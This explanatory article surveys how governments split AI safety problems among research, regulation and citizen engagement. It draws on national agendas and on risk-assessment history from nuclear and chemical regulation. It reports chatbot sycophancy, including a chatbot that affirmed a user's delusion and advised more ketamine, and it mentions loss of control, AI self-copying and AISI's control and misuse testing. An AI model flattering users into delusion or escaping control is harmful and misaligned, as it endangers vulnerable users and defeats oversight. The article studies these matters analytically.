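# How governments divide AI safety problems among technical research, regulation and public engagement

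## AI safety problems and the three ways governments deal with them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the damage their spread does to society. It became a subject of international diplomacy in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Governments now deal with it by funding research, making rules, and consulting the public. Each of these three approaches puts questions before different people with different powers.

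An AI safety problem usually raises several questions, so governments rarely assign the whole problem to technical research, regulation or public engagement. They divide up the questions instead. If a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, for example, researchers have to find out how often that happens, regulators have to decide what companies must do about it, and the public has to say how much privacy people should give up to prevent it.

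### What counts as an AI safety problem

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by an international group of experts whom governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, is the closest thing to a shared list of risks. It sorts them into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide use across the economy and society, and the report covers two of them, damage to jobs and to people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

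Other documents divide the field slightly differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore, gives loss of control its own heading. Problems can also leave the safety agenda without being solved. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel.

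Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The Singapore agenda leaves out the software that steers self-driving cars because it is not general-purpose. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a rule for "frontier models" can cover different products from one year to the next.

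### What each route produces

Research produces measurements and methods. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, some under other names, to do this work. These technical bodies test advanced AI and research its risks, usually without the power to compel companies. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists three functions for them: evaluating systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. An institute can discover that a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of fifty, but the discovery does not oblige anyone to act.

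Rules create duties and penalties, and they need a regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, set or enforce duties, and impose penalties. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, can request information from the companies that supply models and impose sanctions on them. Legislators seldom write engineering detail into the law. They often leave it to a technical standard, a detailed specification that members of a standards body agree on and that legislators may then use in a law to define how a company meets its duty.

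Public engagement produces judgements about values and priorities, such as what people would accept, what they would give up and which harm they want dealt with first. In a written consultation, the government invites anyone to comment on a proposal or question by a deadline. In practice, this favours companies and campaign groups with staff to write replies. A citizens' panel is a group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. A panel costs more than a consultation and includes fewer people, but they are people who would not have answered a consultation.

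The three routes also take different amounts of time, and governments can't always wait for the slowest. AI capabilities change quickly and evidence of harm arrives late, so a government that legislates early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for proof leaves people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They present the evidence but don't recommend policies.

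### Three things "technical" can describe

When officials call a problem "technical", they generally mean that experts should handle it. But the word can describe a problem's cause, its remedy, or the expertise needed to judge it, and a problem can be technical in one of these senses and not in the others.

The cause of an AI safety problem and its remedy can belong to different fields. When a criminal clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, the cause is an ordinary human motive with a new tool, but part of the remedy may still be technical, such as software that detects synthetic speech. Advances in engineering cause job losses, but no change to a model's code will retrain a redundant translator, and economists are best placed to judge the damage.

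Sexual abuse images of children show why the distinction matters for policy. Casper and Mindermann describe the science here as comparatively mature. Developers can filter such material out of training data, and classifiers can detect much of what gets through. They say the remaining obstacles are mostly standardisation and adoption, along with safeguards that users can remove from a model once they have downloaded it. Removable safeguards are a research problem, whereas adoption requires somebody with the power or the money to make companies use technical remedies that already exist. The Singapore agenda goes further, even though its scope excludes policy research. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

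### One problem taken apart: the chatbot that agrees

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) recounts that Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks came to believe he was living in a false universe and had to escape it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Researchers suspect sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their existing beliefs.

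**How often does it happen?** This is a research question, and so far researchers have answered related questions better than this one. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300, but its count doesn't show how many go unrecorded. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is some 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

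It is harder still to establish whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have been well. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking and found that user and chatbot can amplify each other's false beliefs. Over time, the largest influence was the chatbot's own earlier output, which kept pulling its later replies in the same direction. This is good evidence about how a delusional spiral continues once it exists, but a health ministry can't use it to estimate how many spirals there are, because the logs came only from people already affected.

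Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text, then tune it on example questions and answers, then adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, is usually attributed to the preference stage, because people like agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

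The finding matters for assigning blame as well as for engineering. A company can say that it gave people what they wanted if users' preferences produce sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues point out that more of the responsibility falls on its choice of training data if the earlier stages produce it. A legislator deciding who should pay for the harm would want to know which is true.

The matter isn't settled, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Even before the later stages of training, every model deferred to a claim that the user had put into the question. At that point the models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but all of them did so after later training. A long delusional conversation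 looks more like the second behaviour to an outsider, but neither team tested such conversations, so applying their results to a case like that of Torres is a guess.

Developers can reduce the problem before researchers agree on its cause. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Large differences between existing models also suggest that developers have a good deal of control. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that, in simulated delusional conversations, between 73% and 81% of the emotionally supportive replies from open-source models also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for the two proprietary models.

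Judging these replies still takes mostly clinical expertise. OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors to write model answers, rate replies and advise on its approach, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 65% figure also measures a fall in departures from a standard of good behaviour that OpenAI wrote itself, with clinicians' advice. The problem has an at least partly technical cause and a technical remedy that seems to work, but a government that assigned it only to computer scientists would leave out the clinicians needed to judge the replies.

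**Must companies test for it and report it?** No experiment can answer this, because it is a question about what the law should demand. In the United States, the answers have come mainly from the states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies some common themes in the twelve laws, including telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting minors and having a protocol for crises.

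California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. According to *A Victory for Children*, a summary from Senator Steve Padilla's office, operators must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before they release it or substantially change it, submit to independent audits, and set up a way to report incidents. They are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery. This rule relies on research, since what counts as "reasonable" will depend on which measures work.

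The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that design features such as sycophancy cause emotional harm across a population, but growing evidence of a correlation. California's legislature passed Adam's Law anyway, with four votes against across both chambers. That is a defensible answer to the evidence dilemma when the users are children, but the law does not protect adults like Torres, a working accountant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes one of the weaker instruments available for adults, a letter in which state attorneys general demanded that developers adopt policies against outputs that encourage delusions.

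**How far should a company watch private conversations to prevent it?** Casper and Mindermann list monitoring to identify vulnerable users among their research priorities. Researchers can make this monitoring more accurate, but even a very accurate detector would flag many people who show no signs of illness. At OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that was right about 99% of people, ill or well, would correctly flag 693 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 users who show no such signs, so roughly fourteen out of every fifteen people flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

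Whether it is acceptable to flag healthy users by mistake depends on what happens after a flag. A gentler reply does a healthy user very little harm, but a call to the police or a relative does a great deal, and some people would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew it might happen. Adam's Law settles part of this for children by requiring notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. For adults, there is no obvious person to notify, and reasonable people who agree on every number in the calculation can still disagree about how to respond.

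A government also cannot infer the public's answer from how people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, a category that includes distorting their picture of reality. What people enjoy at the time may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it, which is the case for putting the question to a citizens' panel. The panel's answer would also shape the research. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues studied only single transcripts and did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their method is likely to miss a delusion that takes weeks to form.

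## How national agendas sort AI safety problems

Before a government can put an AI safety problem to researchers, regulators or the public, someone has to write it down and label it, and much of this happens in a handful of published agendas and frameworks. Institutes use these documents to recruit staff and steer other people's funding, so a problem with its own heading is more likely to get a team than one that appears only as an example.

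Governments can sort AI safety problems by cause, by kind of harm, by the stage in a system's life when somebody could step in, or by the department responsible. Most national agendas mix these methods. Suppose a boy uses an app to turn a photo of a classmate into a nude. Sorted by cause, this is malicious use. By kind of harm, it is sexual abuse. By stage, it could be a failure to filter the training data, a weak safeguard in the finished model, or a failure to detect the picture once he shares it. The department responsible could be the one in charge of policing, schools or online platforms. All of these labels are accurate, but they assign the problem to different people.

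### Sorting by cause

Bengio and colleagues sort mainly by cause, dividing eight risks among malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Sorting problems by cause is useful because different causes often need different defences. Fraudsters will look for ways round a safeguard, whereas a model that invents a legal citation isn't trying to evade one. The drawback is that one person's experience can be split across several headings. The conversations that drew Eugene Torres into a delusion would fall partly under reliability, which includes misleading advice, and partly under autonomy, which includes the effects of companion chatbots. Mental health has no heading of its own, so a health ministry would have to gather the relevant evidence from several chapters.

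The 2026 edition also limits its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and concentrates on matters that remain especially uncertain. This makes sense for a scientific report, which can contribute most where little is known, but it can exclude serious harms that older systems already cause, such as discrimination.

China's main document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, divides up causes differently. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it as non-binding guidance on nearly thirty risks. They expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would with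 a similar document.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 sorts risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as models that nobody can explain or training data that leads to discriminatory output. Application risks arise when people use AI, and include scams and access to knowledge about weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, notes that the last category was new in 2025. The 2024 version had only a vague sentence about AI changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

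The Chinese and international schemes classify some of the same dangers quite differently. In the international scheme, Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a malfunction. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that China's Framework 2.0 treats the possibility of AI copying itself and competing with humans for control as a derivative risk, alongside falling demand for labour and pressure on electricity, land and water. An official working from the international list would probably send loss of control to engineers. The Chinese category makes it look more like a question of long-term social policy, although the framework also offers engineering remedies, including circuit breakers and "one-click control". China's list also includes bias and energy use, which the 2026 international report dropped.

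According to Sheehan and Singer, the core of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is its pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives watermarking and kill switches as examples of the technical measures. A separate chapter of the framework covers governance measures such as laws, ethics reviews, evaluation systems and shared databases of risks.

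The pairing works best where engineers have something to adjust. For example, to limit the spread of weapons knowledge, the framework tells developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material from training data. The pairing works less well for open-source models, which anybody can download and modify. Here the framework proposes that developers assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from one model to another, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer reasonably call unsatisfying.

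TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, kept the same three categories. In the Chinese text, technical countermeasures take up about two pages for inherent risks, three for application risks and one for derivative risks. This split is roughly what one would expect, because a developer can filter a dataset or install an off switch, but no comparable technical measure exists for a shrinking job market.

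The new version also sorts risks by type of system, listing those from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and those from robots separately. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He argued that governance has to change because what agents do online now affects the physical world. He added that regulators can use the framework to assess companies even though it isn't compulsory.

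### Sorting by harm and by department

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six risk areas:

- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to carry out or support cyberattacks.
- **Dual-use science:** misuse of systems that are highly capable at scientific work.
- **Criminal misuse:** AI assistance with a range of other crimes.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
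- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads through the economy and society.
- **Human influence:** manipulation, persuasion and deception of people by AI.

Several of these areas match existing parts of the British state. The Institute's cyber researchers work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its criminal misuse researchers work with the Home Office and law enforcement, so a finding about fraud can go to officials who can act on it. Australia makes the connection more directly by arranging its list of priorities by minister.

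The AI Security Institute chooses areas to work on by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes that risk much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the solution. These criteria are sensible for an organisation with a limited number of experts, but they exclude many problems. The agenda has no heading for discrimination, privacy or copyright, and it mentions child sexual abuse material only as an "emerging area" that the Institute is exploring.

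Two further strands of work improve measurement across all the risk areas. One tests whether evaluations are accurate and statistically sound. The other tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, because testing it below its full ability will underestimate what a determined criminal could do with it.

The agenda then has three strands of work on solutions. In Safeguard Analysis, researchers attack the technical measures meant to prevent misuse, looking for weaknesses. Control uses monitoring and restrictions to stop a model from doing damage if its goals differ from its operators' goals. Alignment research looks for ways to build systems that don't try to cause harm.

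All three deal with the model or with the software and access rules around it. For Societal Resilience, the Institute instead plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI, combining usage data with interviews, case studies and field observations, and to work out mitigations with other experts once it understands the risks. Measuring first is reasonable, but it leaves defences against labour market risks for later, while a group of people is already working on defences against the cyber risks in the agenda.

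The agenda deliberately leaves out the details of the Institute's work on dual-use science, and the Institute considers its full methods and research objectives too sensitive to publish. Other gaps come from the choice of test. To see whether models would help criminals, the Institute and its government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, including one about how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to produce a large dataset, gave them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

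The Institute acknowledges that this method covers only text, measures only whether the model complies, and gives the model a single request with no follow-up. A model could pass easily and still undress people in photographs, because the test contains no pictures. The Institute plans to add images, audio and video, but the example it gives is impersonation in scams.

### Sorting by stage of a system's life

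The Singapore Consensus covers technical research but not AI policy research, and it sorts problems mainly by when somebody can act on them. It divides the field into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, so that a company can decide whether to build or release a system. Development covers specifying how the system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when necessary. The fourth area is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from AI misuse and failure.

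The scheme rests on defence in depth, an idea from safety engineering in which several imperfect layers of protection back one another up. To prevent a biological attack, for example, researchers can measure how much a model would help an attacker, developers can filter dangerous material out of its training data, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Each layer will miss some threats, but the hope is that another will catch them.

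Sorting by stage helps engineers see where a method fits, but it is less useful to ministers, who usually start from a harm. The Singapore agenda therefore includes a guide for policymakers that re-sorts the same research into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

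Sexual deepfakes are much easier to find in the guide, where they share a heading with child safety, than in the main agenda. Job losses do not appear in the guide. The closest heading is AI agents in the economy, but its priorities concern the reliability and security of agents, which companies want before they adopt them. Better agents might well displace more workers. An employment minister who read only the guide could conclude that researchers had nothing to offer on job losses, although the main agenda says they should study AI's effects on labour.

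China has moved towards sorting by stage as well. Framework 1.0 gave separate safety guidelines to different groups, such as developers and users. Version 2.0 replaced them with guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in the new guidelines. SESEC sees the change as a way to leave fewer gaps, and it probably is, but sorting by stage makes it easier to overlook who has to act, especially when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third runs the product.

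TC260 also grades risks by severity, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The European Union's AI Act likewise has risk tiers. A grade can help a regulator decide how strict to be, but the regulator also needs another classification to identify the problem.

### Where sexual deepfakes and job losses end up

Sexual deepfakes and job losses make a good comparison because they differ so much. A sexual deepfake has a perpetrator, an identifiable victim and software that a developer could change, whereas a job loss may have none of these, and the system involved may be working as its makers intended.

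| Agenda | Label for sexual deepfakes | Remedy | Label for job loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Child sexual abuse material only, as an "emerging area" outside the six risk areas | Still exploring options | Threats to economic stability, under societal resilience | Track the risk, then develop mitigations with other experts |
| Casper and Mindermann | Child safety and image-based abuse | Filtered training data, safeguards that survive modification, detection and watermarking | One of many social effects to study, with no policy area of its own | Better measurement, and research on what governments and companies can do |
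| Bengio and colleagues | AI-generated content and criminal activity, under malicious use | No policy recommended, but detection tools appear among general resilience measures | Labour market impacts, under systemic risks | No policy recommended |
| China's framework | Deepfakes in general, as an application risk | Labelling, watermarking and detection | Derivative risk | Countermeasures for derivative risks, plus general governance measures |

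Sexual deepfakes are widespread enough that they would justify a heading in any of these documents. Casper and Mindermann cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in a single year that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes. They attribute the growth in such deepfakes partly to openly available models that can produce convincing video, and partly to commercial providers without effective safeguards.

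That may also be why the British agenda gives the problem so little space. If anybody can download a model that makes these pictures, the most advanced systems may not make the risk much worse, and the problem does badly on one of the Institute's three criteria. Adult victims don't appear in the agenda at all, so the country's largest concentration of government AI researchers has no stated plan to work on the problem for adults. Police and the online safety regulator, Ofcom, do deal with images of adults.

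Published descriptions of China's Framework 2.0 concentrate on deception. Jiang mentions detection tools for official information and for evidence in court, and Geopolitechs refers to deepfakes that mislead or defraud people. A detector built for a courtroom could also identify a fake nude, but the girl pictured already knows it is fake. She needs someone to take it down and stop the next one. Grouping both problems under the technical category "deepfakes" obscures how much their remedies differ.

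All four schemes include job loss, so the complaint that safety agendas ignore it is out of date. But none offers much of a remedy, partly because the size of the problem is uncertain. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and disagreement among economists about what would follow. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since evidence about loss of control is also thin and these agendas contain pages of research on preventing it. Engineers can at least try to build a better monitor, whereas the obvious responses to unemployment are retraining, benefits and taxation, in which AI safety researchers have no special expertise.

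### Does a technical agenda define safety too narrowly?

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made an early version of this objection in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, an editorial published in *Science* in July 2023, while Britain was preparing for the first summit. They argued that the emerging technical agenda was inadequate, and that technologists shouldn't decide on their own which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it or are affected by it.

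An agenda can narrow safety by leaving out a subject, as the British one does with adult victims of sexual deepfakes, or by including the subject but limiting the remedies. Judging by these four documents, limited remedies are now the bigger problem. A government that took its whole response from the Singapore agenda would address job losses only with better statistics. It would have filters, watermarks and detectors for sexual deepfakes, but no plan for prosecuting offenders or supporting victims.

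Casper and Mindermann concede much of this. They call for stronger incentives and accountability, and they write in their conclusion that better tools do little for public education, the fair distribution of benefits or checks on power. They also acknowledge that much of the world's population has no part in the conversation, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. They defend these limits by saying that they set out to write a research agenda and that governments need other documents as well. That is fair if somebody writes those documents and ministers don't treat this one as a complete list.

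The best argument for a narrow remit is that rivals can agree on it. Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because an accident is bad for both. Some evaluations, risk management standards, and ways of verifying that others are keeping their promises give a competitor little advantage. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on who should own the gains from AI, or what a chatbot may say about a government.

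There is some evidence that a narrow remit attracts wider participation. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. China nominated an expert to advise on the international report, which makes no policy recommendations. But the Singapore contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers or governments. The narrow remit also did not bring in the US government, the one that matters most to American developers. The United States is not among the countries that nominated advisers to the international report, and the Singapore contributors include no US government body.

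Agreement may also not require a short list of subjects. The 2025 edition of the international report came out of the same summit and covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. China's framework includes job losses and energy use alongside loss of control. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data, none of which is among the eight risks. Governments seem willing to put their names to a broad description of the problem, but they avoid giving advice about what to do in these joint documents. The international report could therefore probably cover more subjects without losing its sponsors, as long as it still made no recommendations.

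The addition of societal resilience to research agendas supports both sides to some extent. Britain added it to its agenda in 2025. The Singapore agenda added it to its three existing areas in 2026, because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. Lazar and Nelson's side can take this as a concession, since a group of mostly technical researchers concluded after a year of incidents that it had to look beyond the model to hospitals, power grids and the institutions that would have to cope when safeguards failed.

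The two agendas use "societal resilience" differently. Britain uses it for a risk area that includes overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in employment, while Singapore uses it for a set of remedies. Engineers can build or help design most of these remedies: ways to trace AI-generated content, identity systems for agents, tools for patching software and shared systems for reporting incidents. Casper and Mindermann describe incident reporting and common standards for agents as areas where rivals have a mutual interest. Singapore's agenda therefore expanded while keeping the kind of subject on which competitors can agree, as defenders of a narrow remit would have hoped.

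The boundary is already hard to maintain. The Singapore researchers also want to redesign markets and other institutions for a world with many AI agents, partly so that competition from AI doesn't gradually disempower people. In the section where they note how hard it is to forecast effects on education, labour and equality, they also call for research into which measures governments and companies could use to reduce the risks. That seems hard to do without AI policy research, which the agenda excludes.

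## Which questions science can answer and which it cannot

Regulators of radiation, toxic chemicals and nuclear reactors were arguing about where research ends and policy begins long before anyone wrote an AI safety agenda. Most of the theory about dividing work between experts, officials and citizens comes from those arguments. The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg thought it was too simple to say that scientists establish the facts and politicians decide what to do about them, partly because scientists have no way to establish some of the facts.

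### Trans-scientific questions

In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific language but science cannot answer them. Some would cost far too much to answer, such as what a tiny dose of radiation does to a population. Others concern things that vary too much to predict, above all the behaviour of a particular person. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, and no social scientist could have worked it out for him. Others depend on what is valuable, such as which field of research deserves more money.

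A psychiatrist may be able to say which chatbot users are at higher risk of delusions, but not whether a particular user, such as Eugene Torres, would develop one. No study can establish how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent these delusions.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is good and matters for budgets. A government can sensibly pay for research into why a language model flatters people, even if the answer takes ten years, but it would waste money by paying researchers to discover the correct amount of privacy.

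Weinberg wanted a different procedure for each part of a dispute. His example was the supersonic passenger aircraft that Americans were then arguing about. Scientists could settle among themselves whether extra sunlight causes skin cancer. The evidence that the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer was less direct, and he thought formal hearings might help there, with experts from both sides facing cross-examination. He thought politics should decide whether to build the aircraft, given everything else the money could buy.

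He liked hearings because they pressed experts to admit where their knowledge ends. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side had been willing to say that nobody could resolve the question. He was more worried about the public joining in before scientists had finished their work, but thought it had done some good on balance. American reactors had containment shells at a time when Soviet engineers, who faced no such public debate, considered them unnecessary.

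### The arithmetic of rare harms

Weinberg's best-known example concerns mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that American authorities considered acceptable, would raise the rate by half a per cent. He estimated that checking this directly at 95% confidence would require 8 billion mice.

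A simplified example shows why the number is so large. Suppose one mouse in a thousand has a mutation even without the radiation. In two groups of a million mice each, researchers would expect about 1,000 mutations in the group without radiation and 1,005 in the group with it. But a count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root, by chance, so they couldn't detect an increase of five.

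Larger groups help only slowly, because the number of extra mutations grows in proportion to the number of mice, while the chance variation grows with the square root of that number. For the extra mutations to reach twice the typical chance difference between the groups, each group needs about 320,000 mutations, which requires about 320 million mice. If the mutation is ten times rarer, each group needs about 3.2 billion mice.

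Detecting an effect 30 times as large takes roughly 900 times fewer animals. Weinberg considered raising the dose by that much, but the experiment would still have needed about 10 million mice. The researchers would then have had to guess the effect at the lower dose, which was the original question.

Testing an AI system is easier in one respect. Testers are often looking for something that should never happen, so they don't have to pick it out from a background rate. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* independent conversations without a single failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

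(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

The table applies this to a service with 800 million conversations a week, or one for each weekly user ChatGPT had in late 2025.

| Conversations tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week that the bound still allows |
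|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 800 |
| 2.4 billion | 1 in 800 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test cannot show this. If the testers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

A well-funded laboratory could run three million test conversations, which is a big advantage over experiments on mice. Grading them is harder, because at five minutes each it would take people 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. Testers can use another model to grade the conversations, but if it misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

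The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute built its criminal misuse test by rewording a set of requests many times. If a tester writes 50 requests and rewords each one a thousand times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 50,000 trials count as only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%. Criminals also search for the wording that works, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Strictly speaking, testers also have to restart the count when the developer updates the model.

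Some failures are too rare or too catastrophic for repeated trials. Weinberg discussed estimates that a reactor would have a catastrophic accident about once in ten million years of operation. Engineers calculated these figures from the failure rates of individual parts. He distrusted them because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if none had an accident, the 3/*n* rule would only show that the rate was below three in ten million per reactor per year, which is three times the estimate. Anyone who calculates the chance of an AI system escaping human control has the same problem, with much less data about the parts.

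Sometimes the question can be made less important. By 1972 engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original rules allowed, so knowing what the original dose did mattered less. Similarly, a bank that requires a person to approve every payment an AI agent makes has less need to know how often the agent would send money to the wrong place.

### Separating the assessment from the decision

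During the 1970s, American agencies fought with industry and campaigners over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Critics suspected that officials were adjusting the science to suit the rules they wanted, and some proposed that someone else do the scientific assessments. Congress asked for a study of this proposal, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

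The committee distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to describe a danger, from risk management, which weighs the options and chooses what to do. It divided assessment into four steps. They were designed for chemicals, but they fit a companion chatbot fairly well:

- **Hazard identification:** does the chatbot cause delusions at all?
- **Dose-response assessment:** how does the risk change with hours of use?
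- **Exposure assessment:** how many people use it for that long?
- **Risk characterisation:** how many delusions should we expect, and how uncertain is that number?

Management begins with the next question, which is whether to restrict the chatbot, put warnings on it or leave it alone.

The committee rejected giving the two jobs to separate organisations. It wanted the existing agencies to do both, with a clear conceptual distinction between them, written assessments and independent scientific review. A separate body would respond more slowly to what regulators needed, and moving scientists there would not give them better data.

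The committee also found that assessors could not avoid policy choices. In the report's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, it listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors had to choose between methods without a definitive scientific answer. These choices could greatly change the estimated risk. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals and was designed to measure only a 1% increase in tumours, but regulators were often concerned with risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. To estimate such small risks, assessors had to extend a curve beyond the data. For one cancer-causing compound, three ways of extending the curve produced estimates of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion for the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million, a 90-fold difference between the lowest and highest.

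The committee's remedy was to write guidelines in advance, so that an assessor could not pick a lenient curve for a chemical the agency wanted to allow. AI testers could do the same by deciding how to count borderline answers before they see the results.

In 1996 another committee of the Council concluded that the earlier scheme brought the public in too late, and argued in *Understanding Risk* that scientists can do excellent work on the wrong question. The US Environmental Protection Agency had just spent $6 million reassessing dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and had still not settled how dangerous it was. Even a perfect answer would have told people near a proposed waste incinerator only part of what they wanted to know. They might also care about the other chemicals, the value of their houses, and why their town had so many toxic sites already.

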